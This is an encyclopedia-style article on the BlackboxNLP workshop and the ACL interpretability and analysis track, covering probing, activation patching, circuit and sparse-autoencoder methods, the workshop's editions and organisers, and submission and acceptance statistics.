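# The BlackboxNLP workshop and the interpretability and analysis track at ACL conferences

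## Background: the conferences, the two research communities and their methods

BlackboxNLP is a yearly workshop on how neural language models work inside. It began in 2018 alongside one of the main conferences in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Since 2020, the main conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's scholarly society, have also had a submission area, or track, for the same kind of research. The track is called "Interpretability and Analysis of Models for NLP". Interpretability is the attempt to explain how a model gets from its input to its output.

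That became a problem when neural networks replaced NLP systems built from features that engineers had picked by hand, such as a word's ending or its part of speech. Belinkov and Glass (2018) point out in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* that one could, at least in theory, look up how much importance an older system gave to each feature. A neural network has no such list of features. It turns each word into a string of numbers and passes these through layers of arithmetic, with settings learned from data, to produce a translation or a next word. The numbers in between, called activations, have no labels. Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen (2019) wrote in *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP*, their report on the first workshop, that neural networks improved accuracy but typically made the system harder to understand.

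Between about 2016 and 2018, many researchers wanted to know whether neural networks that had been taught no grammar had learned the grammatical categories that engineers used to supply by hand. Agreement between subject and verb became a favourite test case. In the unfinished sentence "The keys to the cabinet ...", an example from *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016), the next word should be "are" because the subject is "keys", but the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular and can lead a model to predict "is". Linguists call a noun like "cabinet" an agreement attractor. According to Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) in *Under the Hood*, a model that gets such sentences right has to detect the number of the subject, store it while processing the words in between, and work out which noun belongs to which verb. Researchers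 did not know where in the network any of this happens.

### The conferences and how papers reach them

ACL is the name of both the society and its annual conference. The other leading conference is Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP). In this field, a conference paper is a full publication, much like a journal article in other fields, and acceptance is competitive. According to ACL's *2021Q3 Reports* (2021), EMNLP 2020 accepted 752 of 3,359 submissions, about 22%, and 2,633 primary reviewers worked under 196 area chairs to select them.

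A track is the topic area under which authors submit a paper. Authors currently choose from about thirty tracks, such as machine translation and summarization, and their choice helps match the paper with area chairs and reviewers who know the subject. A workshop is a smaller meeting on one theme, with its own organisers and call for papers. The organisers apply to hold it at a larger conference, which sets aside days for the workshops it accepts. At ACL 2026, these were the two days before the main conference. BlackboxNLP announced in March 2026 that EMNLP had accepted it for that year.

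BlackboxNLP accepts archival papers and non-archival extended abstracts, according to its 2026 *Call for Papers*. An archival paper reports finished, unpublished work in at most eight pages. Reviewers judge it without knowing who wrote it. Accepted archival papers appear in the ACL Anthology, the society's online library, and cannot be published elsewhere. An extended abstract has two pages and may describe work in progress or work already published at another venue. The authors present it at the workshop, but it does not appear in the proceedings.

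The main conferences have a second tier of papers, called Findings. It began with EMNLP 2020, whose organisers wanted to publish strong papers that had not been accepted to the main programme. The preface to ACL's *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics* (2020) calls the series a "companion" to the conferences. According to ACL's *Main Conference* call for 2026, the organisers will automatically consider for Findings any paper they reject from the main conference.

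Reviewing for these venues runs largely through ACL Rolling Review (ARR), a shared system that separates reviewing a paper from accepting it. Authors submit their paper to a common pool, where reviewers assess it and an area chair summarizes the reviews. The authors can then revise and resubmit, or commit the paper with its reviews to a conference or workshop, whose chairs decide whether to accept it. For ACL 2026, the submission deadline was 5 January and the commitment deadline was 14 March, with decisions on 4 April. In 2023, ACL told its members that its coordinated conferences would accept submissions only through ARR. BlackboxNLP still accepts direct submissions as well as papers with ARR reviews. Since October 2026, ARR has capped submissions at what its reviewers can handle, and it guarantees a review only to papers whose authors provide a qualified reviewer.

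### Two communities

Two groups of researchers do most of this work. The NLP interpretability community publishes mainly through ACL venues. The mechanistic interpretability community developed outside those venues, around forums such as LessWrong and a series of blog posts known as the Circuits threads, and many of its members joined because they were worried about existential risk from AI. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, find that once both groups had turned to language models, they differed mainly in culture, although the word "mechanistic" suggests a difference in method. Both groups use the methods described below.

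### Behavioural tests, saliency and attention

A behavioural test uses only a model's inputs and outputs. The researcher feeds in "The keys to the cabinet" and checks whether the model gives "are" a higher probability than "is". Linzen and colleagues did this with sentences from Wikipedia and an LSTM, a type of network that reads a sentence word by word and was then standard. Their language model chose the wrong verb form in only 6.78% of cases, but most sentences are easy. A network trained specifically to predict the verb's number was wrong less than 5% of the time, even though it saw only the nouns in each sentence. On sentences with a single attractor, such as "cabinet" in the example above, even a far larger language model from Google failed 28.5% of the time. Later models do much better. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, describes them as generally good at agreement even over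 long distances, though the results still depend on the distance and the particular words.

A good test score does not show how the model arrived at its answer. Saliency analysis gives each input word a score for its influence on the output. In "The keys to the cabinet", "keys" should ideally score high and "cabinet" low. *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs* (2020) applies this method to a similar phrase, "The keys on the table".

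Attention analysis uses weights that the model already computes. Transformers, the network design behind today's language models, contain many attention heads, and each head computes how much every word should draw on every other word. A researcher can plot these weights to see whether the position of the verb draws on "keys".

Attention plots can miss much of the route that information takes through a model. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, studied BERT, a transformer that learns by filling in blanked-out words. When they blocked attention from the blank to the subject noun, accuracy on agreement fell by about 10%. When they blocked attention to the noun from every word in the sentence, it fell by up to 40%. Most of the information evidently reached the blank through other words, so a plot of the direct link would have shown only a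 small part of the route.

### Probes, and the difference between encoded and used information

A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a property from a model's activations. The researcher freezes the model, runs it on sentences in which the property is already known, and records the activations at some layer. Half the job is then done, and what remains is to train the classifier on those recordings. For grammatical number the classifier can be very simple. If r is the list of activations at the word "keys", a linear probe computes

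P(singular | r) = σ(θ·r + b)

where θ and b are numbers the probe learns and σ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. In geometrical terms, θ is a direction in the space of activations, with singular nouns towards one end and plural nouns towards the other. If the probe does well on new sentences, the usual inference is that the activations encode number.

High probe accuracy does not necessarily show that a network has learned the property being probed. Alishahi and colleagues describe an experiment in which probes predicted parts of speech quite accurately from an untrained LSTM with random weights. The LSTM's activations still reflected which words were nearby, and the probe could learn to predict parts of speech from that information.

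Even if the probe is sound and finds "plural" at "keys" every time, the model may not choose "are" because of what the probe found. The model may also encode the same fact in another form, or at another word, and use that instead. Belinkov and Glass cite a case from machine translation in which a classifier could read the tense of a sentence from the network's activations about 90% of the time, but the translations had the right tense only 79% of the time, so some of what the network encoded did not reach the output.

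Lasri and colleagues call an encoding functional if the model relies on it and spurious if it does not, and they proposed a way to tell which is which: remove the encoding and see whether the model gets worse at a task that requires it. They trained a linear probe for number on BERT's activations and then deleted the direction the probe had found, replacing each r with

r − (θ·r / ‖θ‖²) θ

which flattens the activations along θ and leaves everything else as it was. They repeated the two steps until no linear probe could recover number any more, and then had BERT choose verb forms. Its accuracy dropped, so BERT had been using that information. An obvious worry is that so much deletion would damage any model. But when they deleted from the noun the directions they had learned from verbs, BERT did about as well as before, which makes general damage an unlikely explanation. It also means that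 BERT encodes number differently in nouns and verbs.

Together, two of their results clearly show the gap between the information a model encodes and the information it uses. A probe can read a noun's number almost perfectly at all twelve of BERT's layers, but deleting that information from the noun harms the model's choice of verb only up to the eighth layer. In the last few layers, a probe can still detect that "keys" is plural, but the model's choice of verb no longer depends on the information stored there.

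### Causal interventions and activation patching

Deleting a direction is one kind of causal intervention, which means changing a model's activations and measuring how the output changes. Other interventions act on single neurons. In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) used these to study agreement. They found two distinct mechanisms, and the structure of the sentence determined which one the model used.

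Activation patching replaces an activation instead of deleting it. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, describe the procedure using a base input and a source input, which should differ only in the property under study. For example, the base can be "The keys to the cabinet" and the source "The key to the cabinet". The researcher runs the model on the source and saves its activations, then runs it on the base, replacing the activation of one component, such as an attention head, with the saved one. Everything downstream of that head then receives its activation for the singular subject in place of the plural one.

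To measure the effect one needs a number for the model's preference. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use

m = log P("are") − log P("is")

and take the value of m with the patch minus its value without. If the difference is large and negative, the swap has pushed the model towards "is", and that component matters to the choice. If m hardly moves, the component probably does not matter much, at least for this pair of sentences. Testing every component this way is slow, so researchers often estimate all the effects at once from the model's gradients, which measure how sensitive m is to small changes in each activation.

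### Circuits and sparse autoencoders

Patching finds components one at a time. A circuit is a small set of components, with the connections between them, that reproduces the model's behaviour on one task. In the running example, it might contain some components that detect a plural subject, others that carry this information past "cabinet", and others that favour plural verbs.

The standard check is to switch off everything outside the circuit, usually by fixing each outside component at its average value over many sentences, and to see how much of the behaviour survives. Researchers call the result faithfulness:

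faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

Here m(nothing) is the preference that remains when every component is set to its average. If the preference for "are" is 4 in the whole model, 0 in the fully averaged model and 3 in the circuit alone, faithfulness is 0.75. A second measure, completeness, applies the same formula to the rest of the model with the circuit switched off. Its ideal value is 0, since anything higher means that components outside the circuit can also produce the preference.

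What should the components be? Single neurons look like the natural choice, but one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations in terms of more readable units, called features. It approximates each list of activations as

x ≈ f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + ... + b

where each v is a feature's fixed direction, each f says how active that feature is, and b is a constant. The dictionary of features is large; Marks and colleagues used 64 times as many features as there were activations. Training penalises the f values, so that only a few differ from zero for any given word. One feature might be active on plural subjects and on little else. The rewriting is never exact, and in their experiments it missed between 1 and 15% of the variation in the activations.

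Marks and colleagues tested such features on agreement in Pythia-70M, a small language model. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, although some of those nodes represented the part of the model's activations that the autoencoder had failed to capture. When they used neurons instead, they needed around 1,500 to account for half of the performance. This seemed to be good evidence that neurons were the wrong units to analyze.

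Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, ran the same agreement tests on the much larger Llama 3.1 8B and reached a different conclusion. They measured neurons earlier in each layer, before the layer mixes their values together, and used a better estimate of each neuron's effect. About 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and autoencoder features no longer produced smaller circuits. However, circuit size does not measure how easy the components are to interpret, and the crowdworkers whom Marks and colleagues recruited found features significantly easier to interpret than neurons.

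## How the BlackboxNLP workshop works and how it has grown

### The first workshop

Afra Alishahi and Grzegorz Chrupała of Tilburg University founded BlackboxNLP with Tal Linzen, then at Johns Hopkins University. All three held posts in cognitive science. According to their biographies on the BlackboxNLP (2018) website, Alishahi modelled how people acquire language, Linzen worked on psycholinguistics and neural networks, and Chrupała studied networks that learn language from speech and images. They invited people from machine learning, psychology, linguistics and neuroscience to look inside the "neural network black box". The mix was sensible because psychologists and neuroscientists have long studied the human mind, whose workings have to be inferred from evidence.

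The workshop took place in Brussels on 1 November 2018, as part of EMNLP. Alishahi and colleagues reported 75 submissions, and more than 600 EMNLP attendees signed up. The founders put the number of submissions at 76 in the front matter of the proceedings, BlackboxNLP (2018), and thanked the reviewers for handling more of them than expected in very little time.

The three invited talks covered much of the range the founders had in mind. Yoav Goldberg of Bar-Ilan University spoke about what recurrent networks, such as LSTMs, encode about a sentence. Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon University presented models with built-in grammatical structure, which makes them easier to interpret. Leila Wehbe, also of Carnegie Mellon, records people's brain activity while they read and uses the activations of neural networks to model it. Wehbe described this in the talk summary as studying one black box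 with the help of another. *Under the Hood*, the study of subject-verb agreement by Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, won the best paper award.

### Nine editions

The workshop has met every year since, at EMNLP except in 2019, when it was part of ACL. The figures in this table come from the proceedings' front matter, and blank cells mark missing figures.

| Year | Host conference | Place | Submissions | Archival papers | Extended abstracts |
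|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | EMNLP | Brussels | 76 | 33 | 23 |
| 2019 | ACL | Florence | | | |
| 2020 | EMNLP | online | | 31 | 9 |
| 2021 | EMNLP | Punta Cana | | 43 | 8 |
| 2022 | EMNLP | Abu Dhabi | | | |
| 2023 | EMNLP | Singapore | | | |
| 2024 | EMNLP | Miami | | | |
| 2025 | EMNLP | Suzhou | 99 | 28, plus 3 shared-task papers | 26 |
| 2026 | EMNLP | Budapest | | | |

The 2018 figures for papers and abstracts come from counting entries in the table of contents. The number of 2019 papers can be roughly estimated from the ACL Anthology's *BlackboxNLP* page, which lists 29 items for 2019, 33 for 2020 and 44 for 2021. The 2020 and 2021 counts are one or two higher than the number of archival papers the organisers reported, probably because the Anthology also counts the front matter, so the 2019 volume should contain 27 or 28 papers.

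Submissions rose by about 30% between the first workshop in 2018 and the eighth in 2025. The organisers accepted 56 papers and abstracts in 2018 and 57 in 2025, counting the shared task, a competition in which teams worked on the same problem. The acceptance rate therefore fell from about 74% to 58%, which is still far above the 22% for EMNLP's main programme in 2020. The rate for archival papers alone may well be lower, but neither year's front matter splits the submissions into papers and abstracts.

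The workshop accepted 43 archival papers in 2021, about 50% more than the 28 full papers in 2025. Its output has therefore not grown steadily, even though many more people now work on language models than in 2018. Without figures for 2022 to 2024, it is hard to say whether 2021 was the peak.

The figures for submissions and papers show that BlackboxNLP is a well-established workshop of substantial size, but they don't support calling it the largest in NLP. Its founders did not call it that in their report on the first edition, where they wrote only that it had "generated a lot of interest", and the organisers' introductions to the 2018 and 2025 proceedings contain no such claim either. The best evidence for it would be the 600 sign-ups, a large number for a one-day workshop. But that figure comes from a single year, people who sign up do not always attend, and a ranking would need the same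 count for the other workshops.

### How a paper gets in

For the 2026 workshop, direct submissions of archival papers were due by 17 July and papers with ARR reviews by 28 August. BlackboxNLP scheduled decisions on both for 8 September, which left 53 days to review and decide on the direct submissions and 11 days to decide on the papers that already had reviews.

The ARR route dates from 2021, when the organisers accepted 41 archival papers by direct submission and two more through ARR, according to the front matter of BlackboxNLP (2021). Authors whose paper has decent reviews but no place at a main conference do not have to start again, and nobody has to review the paper a second time. Direct submission has also become more useful, because under ARR's new cap a newcomer to the field who cannot supply a qualified reviewer may find it easier to get a paper reviewed at the workshop.

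Review of archival papers is double-blind, with authors' and reviewers' names hidden from each other, but authors may post a preprint (a public draft) at any time. Reviewers can then often identify the authors by searching for the title, so anonymity depends partly on reviewers choosing not to look. The policy lets authors share their results without waiting months, which matters in a fast-moving field. After acceptance, authors get one extra page to respond to the reviewers' comments, and in 2026 they had 12 days to do so.

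Authors may also have the same archival paper under review at the workshop and another venue, but they must withdraw it from the other venue if the workshop accepts it. The organisers have changed the details of this rule several times. In 2018 they allowed authors to submit a paper to both BlackboxNLP and EMNLP, and asked them to report quickly if they withdrew it because another venue had accepted it. By 2025 they had banned dual submission with EMNLP, including papers under review at ARR (BlackboxNLP, 2025). The 2026 rules contain no such ban and leave the matter to the other venue's policy.

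Dual submission can save authors half a year if one venue rejects their paper, because the other is already considering it. But it can also create extra work for reviewers, since two sets of them may read the same paper.

### What the extended abstracts are for

Extended abstracts need not be anonymous and do not go through double-blind review, because they serve a different purpose. Researchers can use them to get feedback on unfinished work and remain free to publish the full paper later. The 2018 abstracts included one on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests for comparing models.

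Abstracts may present published work, so researchers can submit work that has already appeared at a machine learning conference or in a neuroscience journal. This is probably the workshop's most important rule for bringing several disciplines together. Up to 2024, the work had to have appeared "in a non-NLP venue", in the words of the call for BlackboxNLP (2024). In the call for BlackboxNLP (2025), the organisers widened this to any other venue and included papers that had been accepted but had not yet appeared. Researchers can now also present their ACL or EMNLP papers at the workshop, to an audience that is there for interpretability alone.

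The workshop's abstracts leave little trace. The founders printed the 2018 abstracts at the back of the proceedings. According to the BlackboxNLP (2019) website, the organisers posted the 2019 abstracts online and left them out of the proceedings. The proceedings of BlackboxNLP (2025) list that year's 26 abstracts only by title, in the programme, without authors. Anyone who studies the workshop through the Anthology therefore misses almost half of what people presented in 2025, and is especially likely to miss work from outside NLP.

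For some years the workshop included papers from Findings as well as archival papers and abstracts. The organisers of BlackboxNLP (2020) let authors present Findings papers as posters when the series was new. This gave an audience to papers that had already been reviewed and had a place in the Anthology. In 2021, eleven of the 62 presentations were Findings papers, four from the Findings of ACL and seven from the Findings of EMNLP.

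### Talks, posters and panels

The programme committee chooses a few submissions for talks, and the rest become posters. At a poster session, authors stand beside a large printed summary of their work and explain it to whoever stops by. The balance between the two has changed:

| | 2018 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited talks | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Talks on submitted papers | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Poster sessions | 2 | 1 | 2 |
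| Panel discussion | none | 1 | 1 |

In 2018 the talks on submitted papers took two hours, with 12 minutes for each speaker and three for questions. In 2025 they took 45 minutes, while the two poster sessions lasted two and a half hours in total. Full papers appeared in both sessions, including the three that were also presented as talks. Most authors therefore now present their work through conversations at a poster. This suits detailed questions about method, but few papers get the attention of the whole room.

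At the first workshop, in 2018, two of the six morning talks presented extended abstracts, one on sparse attention and the other on extracting grammatical trees from a transformer's attention weights. In 2025, all three talks presented full papers.

Invited speakers let the organisers bring in subjects that the submissions may not cover. At BlackboxNLP (2023), Zhijing Jin of the Max Planck Institute and ETH spoke about causal methods in NLP, and Antoine Bosselut of EPFL described finding small subnetworks that hold particular knowledge in a model. The 2025 speakers were Quanshi Zhang of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Verna Dankers of McGill University. Zhang asked in the title of the talk whether interpretability could help deep learning get past the limits of scaling laws, the regularities that link a model's performance to its size and training data. None of these four talks was about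 the brain, unlike Wehbe's in 2018, although the organisers still name neuroscience and psychology among the fields they draw on.

The workshop had invited talks before it added panels. In 2023 the day ended with an hour-long panel discussion of mechanistic interpretability, and in 2025 the organisers held a round table on the shared task.

### Who runs it

The organisers change gradually, and most of them first wrote or reviewed papers for the workshop. Yonatan Belinkov, who wrote the 2018 survey of analysis methods with Glass, reviewed for the first workshop and became an organiser for the second. Belinkov was still an organiser in 2026, by then a senior lecturer at the Technion in Israel. Dieuwke Hupkes, who co-wrote *Under the Hood*, also joined in 2019, as the list of editors for BlackboxNLP (2019) shows.

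The three founders had handed over by the fourth edition. Alishahi and Chrupała were among the six editors of the BlackboxNLP (2020) proceedings, but no founder was among the seven editors of BlackboxNLP (2021). Four of the 2020 editors stayed on, and the newcomers included Mario Giulianelli, the first author of *Under the Hood*. Jaap Jumelet, an organiser in 2023, had presented work at every edition since 2018, when the workshop included Jumelet's first research paper.

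Six of the seven organisers from 2025 continued in 2026, according to the BlackboxNLP call on ACL's website. The two new organisers, Martin Tutek and Nils Feldhus, had both reviewed for the workshop the year before, and Tutek had also had a paper in the first proceedings. Recruiting this way keeps experience in the group, and it probably helps explain why the paper formats have changed so little in nine years. It also means that the organisers come largely from the NLP interpretability community. All eight organisers in 2026 had university posts. Hosein Mohebbi also worked for a company, Whispp, but none of the eight listed an affiliation with a large AI developer.

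The number of reviewers has grown more slowly than the number of submissions, from 45 named in the 2018 proceedings to 53 in the 2025 proceedings. Some reviewers also had other roles at the workshop. Goldberg was an author and an invited speaker as well as a reviewer in 2018, and Dankers both reviewed and gave an invited talk in 2025.

### The 2026 edition in Budapest

The organisers scheduled the ninth workshop for 28 or 29 October 2026, at EMNLP in Budapest. The main new feature was a special track for papers of up to six pages that repeat earlier interpretability studies and test how well their results hold up. These papers go through double-blind review like other archival papers. The organisers introduced the track because such work is useful but hard to publish. They ran a reproducibility challenge alongside it.

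Much less is on record about the day itself. The BlackboxNLP website had placeholders for the programme and invited speakers, and it listed no awards and no figures for submissions or accepted papers. It is therefore too early to say whether the special track drew many authors or whether submissions kept rising after 2025.

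## How the ACL interpretability and analysis track works

### Why the ACL 2020 chairs created it

Before 2020, ACL's conferences had no track for papers that explain how a model works. From 2018, a researcher who had probed a translation system could submit the paper to the BlackboxNLP workshop. To submit it to the main conference, the researcher had to choose machine translation, machine learning or another track that roughly fitted. Because these papers had no label of their own, it is hard to say how many there were or which tracks took most of them.

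Joyce Chai, Natalie Schluter and Joel Tetreault added the track as program chairs of ACL 2020, in charge of selecting that year's papers. They announced it soon after the 2019 conference in *The First Call for Papers is Out!*, promising that papers on interpreting and analysing models would "get a home". They reasoned that NLP researchers kept improving their models' performance and ought to learn something from it. After the conference, Chai, Schluter and Tetreault (2020) made the point more strongly in *ACL2020 Program Co-Chairs Report*, calling it "critical" to understand how the best models behave.

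The ACL 2020 chairs added four tracks: interpretability and analysis, ethics, theory and formalism, and a special theme on the field's progress so far. Only 12 papers ended up in the theory and formalism track, which the ACL 2021 chairs merged with cognitive modelling. The interpretability track still exists under its original name.

Four of the track's first eight chairs had already been involved in BlackboxNLP. According to ACL's *2020Q1 Reports* (2020), Yoav Goldberg, an invited speaker at the first workshop, led the track. The seven area chairs under him included two of the workshop's founders, Afra Alishahi and Grzegorz Chrupała, and one of its organisers, Yonatan Belinkov.

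### What a track does

The choice of track largely determines who reviews a paper. Each track has one or more senior area chairs, who recruit the area chairs, help pick the reviewers and recommend which papers to accept. Xia, Li and Navigli (2021), in *ACL-IJCNLP 2021 Program Chair Report*, describe how this worked at ACL 2021. After the deadline, software sorted 3,350 papers into 24 tracks according to the subject areas that the authors had selected. Within each track, a second program compared each paper's abstract with those of the reviewers' publications and proposed the closest matches, which the senior area chairs adjusted by hand. A paper about attention heads placed in the translation track would normally have gone to translation reviewers, even if the ideal reviewer was in the interpretability track.

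A poorly matched reviewer can hurt a good paper. *Program Chairs' Report on Peer Review at ACL 2023* (Rogers, Karpinska and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which more than 27% of authors said they had had a reviewer with no interest in their subject. Many reviewers in the survey also complained that they had received papers from the right area but about a task, model or dataset that did not interest them.

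Senior area chairs also work to a rough quota. At ACL 2021, the program chairs asked them to mark about 20% of their papers as certain acceptances and about 60% as rejections. The remaining 20% were borderline, often likely to end up in Findings. These percentages were only a guide, but they push every track towards the same acceptance rate, so a track's rate is a weak measure of its papers' quality.

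Authors often choose a track that the chairs consider wrong. At ACL 2020 they first submitted 164 papers to the new interpretability track, and only 95 were left in the final table. No other track lost as many. The chairs had probably moved most of the missing papers to other tracks, since they moved between 500 and 600 papers that year and only about 10% of papers across the conference were withdrawn or rejected without review. Many authors seem to have thought of their work as interpretability or analysis when the chairs did not. The moves also made the workload manageable, since 164 papers would have left each of the seven area chairs with about 23, well above the program chairs' limit of 15.

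Chai and colleagues recommended that future chairs describe each track more clearly. They also made a "more radical suggestion", to abolish tracks and draw reviewers for every paper from the whole conference. Some tracks had grown to around 300 submissions, and many papers fitted more than one track.

Later chairs kept the tracks and tried to make choosing one easier. The organisers of NAACL 2021, the conference of ACL's North American chapter, wrote a short guide for authors describing each area, according to NAACL-HLT 2021's *Paper Review Process* (2021). They also split the machine learning track in two. At ACL 2021 the chairs moved about 300 papers between tracks, roughly half as many as the year before.

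### A standing area in ACL Rolling Review

ARR made the track a standing area not tied to a single conference. Authors select their area when they submit a paper to the common pool. According to ACL Rolling Review's *Peer review process participants*, ARR's senior area chairs supervise the reviewing but, unlike in the older system, do not recommend papers for acceptance. Acceptance recommendations come after the authors commit the paper to a conference, which has its own senior area chairs. At ACL 2022, authors also selected a track when they committed a paper.

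Each area has a list of keywords to help authors choose. The list in ACL Rolling Review's *Area Keywords at ARR* (2024), which builds on one from ACL 2023, has 15 keywords for interpretability and analysis. Grouped by subject, they are:

| Subject | Keywords |
|---|---|
| Explaining a model's predictions | feature attribution; counterfactual or contrastive explanations; free-text explanations; hierarchical and concept explanations |
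| Testing the explanations | explanation faithfulness; evaluations with human subjects |
| What a model has learned | probing; tracing, discovering or inducing knowledge |
| The data | data influence; shortcuts and artifacts; hardness of samples |
| Reliability | adversarial attacks, examples and training; calibration and uncertainty; robustness |
| Other | topic modelling |

Feature attribution includes the saliency scores described earlier. Data influence is about which training examples shaped a prediction. A shortcut is a cue that lets a model reach the right answer for the wrong reason. Researchers who study calibration check whether a model is right as often as its stated confidence implies.

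The track's keywords cover much more than model internals. They include calibration and adversarial attacks, which researchers can study using only inputs and outputs. The list has no keyword for mechanistic interpretability, circuits, activation patching or sparse autoencoders. "Causality" is listed, but under machine learning.

ARR says that its keyword lists are not exhaustive, so a paper on circuits can still be submitted to the track, though it would probably have to use "probing" or one of the knowledge keywords. The choice of keyword could matter more in future, because ARR plans to use the keywords to match papers with reviewers and to see which subjects have grown enough to need their own area.

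### Submissions and acceptance rates

The figures below come from the program chairs' reports. The ACL 2023 figures list direct submissions separately from papers that came with ARR reviews. Official figures for the track in years after 2023 are hard to find.

| Conference | Submitted to the track | Accepted to main conference | Conference average | Accepted to Findings | Conference average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
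| ACL 2020 | 95 | 29 (30.5%) | 22.7% | | |
| NAACL 2021 | 110 | 28 (25.5%) | 27.2% | | |
| ACL 2021 | 179 | 33 (18.4%) | 21.2% | 34 (19.0%) | 14.7% |
| ACL 2023, direct | 189 | 46 (24.3%) | 20.7% | 53 (28.0%) | 18.4% |
| ACL 2023, through ARR | 20 | 7 (35.0%) | 42.3% | 11 (55.0%) | 21.0% |

In the table, the track's acceptance rate seems well above the conference average in 2020 and, for direct submissions, in 2023. Some of that lead comes from how the chairs counted papers. For ACL 2020, they listed 341 withdrawn and desk-rejected papers (those turned down without review) on a separate line, so these papers lower the conference average but not the rate of any track. Without them, the average rises to 25.2%, which is still clearly below the track's 30.5%.

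For ACL 2023, the interpretability track's lead in main-conference acceptance almost disappears when it is compared only with papers listed under a track. The 26 tracks list only 3,693 of the 4,559 direct submissions the conference received, presumably because authors withdrew most of the others. About 23.8% of the listed papers reached the main conference, compared with 24.3% in the interpretability track. The track's Findings rate was 28.0%, well above the 21.6% for all the listed tracks.

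Something similar happened at ACL 2021. The track's acceptance rate was almost three percentage points below average for the main conference and more than four points above average for Findings. Across both tiers, the chairs accepted 37% of the track's papers, compared with 36% for the whole conference. All these rates include withdrawn papers. In 2023, the chairs accepted 18 of the 20 track papers that came through ARR, but only seven of them to the main conference.

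Reviewers and chairs seem to have judged interpretability papers sound at least as often as other papers, but chosen relatively few of them for the main programme. This evidence is limited because it comes from only two conferences.

At NAACL 2021 the track's acceptance rate was slightly below average. The chairs accepted 12 of 40 short papers (30%) and 16 of 70 long papers (23%), whereas in the conference as a whole long papers did better. The organisers let authors see their reviews in time to withdraw and resubmit to ACL 2021, and authors withdrew hundreds of papers. NAACL would probably have accepted many of these, so its rates are lower than they might have been. Some papers are probably in the totals for both conferences.

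Findings and ARR make it even harder to compare one year with another. ACL 2020 had no Findings, so a solid paper that missed the main conference counted as a rejection. ARR changes which papers reach a conference, because authors tend to commit a paper only if its reviews are good. This is why papers with ARR reviews did about twice as well as direct submissions at ACL 2023.

By 2026 every paper came through ARR, and the acceptance rate depended heavily on the denominator. ACL's *Proceedings of the Conference* (2026) gives a main-conference acceptance rate of 18.9%, or 2,296 of the 12,148 papers submitted in two ARR cycles. Authors committed only 6,564 papers to the conference, which would make the rate about 35%.

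### How fast the track has grown

In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) counted 90 papers in the track at ACL and EMNLP combined in 2020 and 160 in 2023. This 78% increase was the largest of any track that had existed since 2020. The track had 477 papers over the four years, about 7% of all the papers they sorted by track, which made interpretability and analysis the sixth largest of their 27 categories.

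Between 2020 and 2023, the number of main-conference papers in ACL's interpretability and analysis track rose from 29 to 53, an increase of 83%, while the total number of main-conference papers rose by about 38%.

The starting point was low, though, because the chairs of ACL 2020 had moved so many papers out of the track. Submissions grew by only 9% in the next year, from the 164 papers that authors first submitted in 2020 to 179 in 2021. This is probably a fairer comparison than using the 95 submissions in the final table for 2020, which would suggest that interest nearly doubled, because Xia and colleagues took the 2021 figure just after the deadline. Many researchers evidently wanted such a track from the start, and some of the later growth may have occurred because authors and chairs had come to agree on what belonged in it.

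### Blurred boundaries

The count for 2023 also depends on how the tracks were named. In 2022 the EMNLP chairs moved work on language models out of the machine learning track and into a new track called "Language Modeling and Analysis of Language Models". The ACL 2023 chairs kept the separate track but shortened its name to "Large Language Models". It received 252 direct submissions that year, 63 more than the interpretability and analysis track. Rogers and colleagues later wrote that the original name had been better because it included more kinds of work.

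EMNLP 2023 had a track with the longer name, and Mosbach and colleagues counted its papers as interpretability and analysis. They also had a separate category for large language models, so two versions of more or less the same track could be classified differently depending on whether the track's name included the word "analysis". Some of the EMNLP papers were probably about building language models rather than explaining them, which would inflate the total of 160. But the number of papers in the track at ACL, where this problem does not arise, grew at least as fast, so labeling cannot explain all of the growth.

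In April 2024 ACL Rolling Review (ARR) added an area called "Language Modeling", whose name also lacks the word "analysis". An author who has tested a language model on misspelled prompts could reasonably choose either this area or the interpretability and analysis area, and "robustness" is a keyword for both. "Interpretability" is also a keyword for the question answering area, and "transparency" is one for the ethics area. The current ARR call also has areas for language-model agents and for symbolic reasoning, where authors could submit studies of how a model plans or reasons.

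Mosbach and colleagues trained a classifier to predict a paper's track from its title and abstract. It scored only 0.61 out of 1, even with the choices reduced to eleven tracks and a category for everything else. They found that most of the misclassified papers could have gone to the track the classifier picked.

ARR partly addresses the problem of papers that fall between two tracks by letting authors select one or more contribution types as well as an area. One of these types is "Model analysis & interpretability". A researcher who explains how a translation model handles gender can submit the paper to machine translation, where reviewers know the task, and still mark it as interpretability work. The idea comes from ACL 2023, whose organisers were worried about such papers. Their example was a question-answering system whose main merit is efficiency. Reviewers in the question-answering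 track might mark it down for not being more accurate, but reviewers in an efficiency track might know little about question answering.

The number of papers in the track is an unreliable measure of how much interpretability research the conferences publish. It leaves out interpretability papers that authors submitted to the area for the task they studied, and it includes work on topics such as adversarial training that may explain little about how a model works inside.

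### The ACL 2026 theme

In 2026, ACL had a second track for interpretability work. Each ACL conference can have a special theme with its own track, and that year's theme was "Explainability of NLP Models". The program chairs wanted to move away from accepting a model's predictions without scrutiny, and they gave healthcare, finance and law as fields where the reasons for a decision matter as much as the decision.

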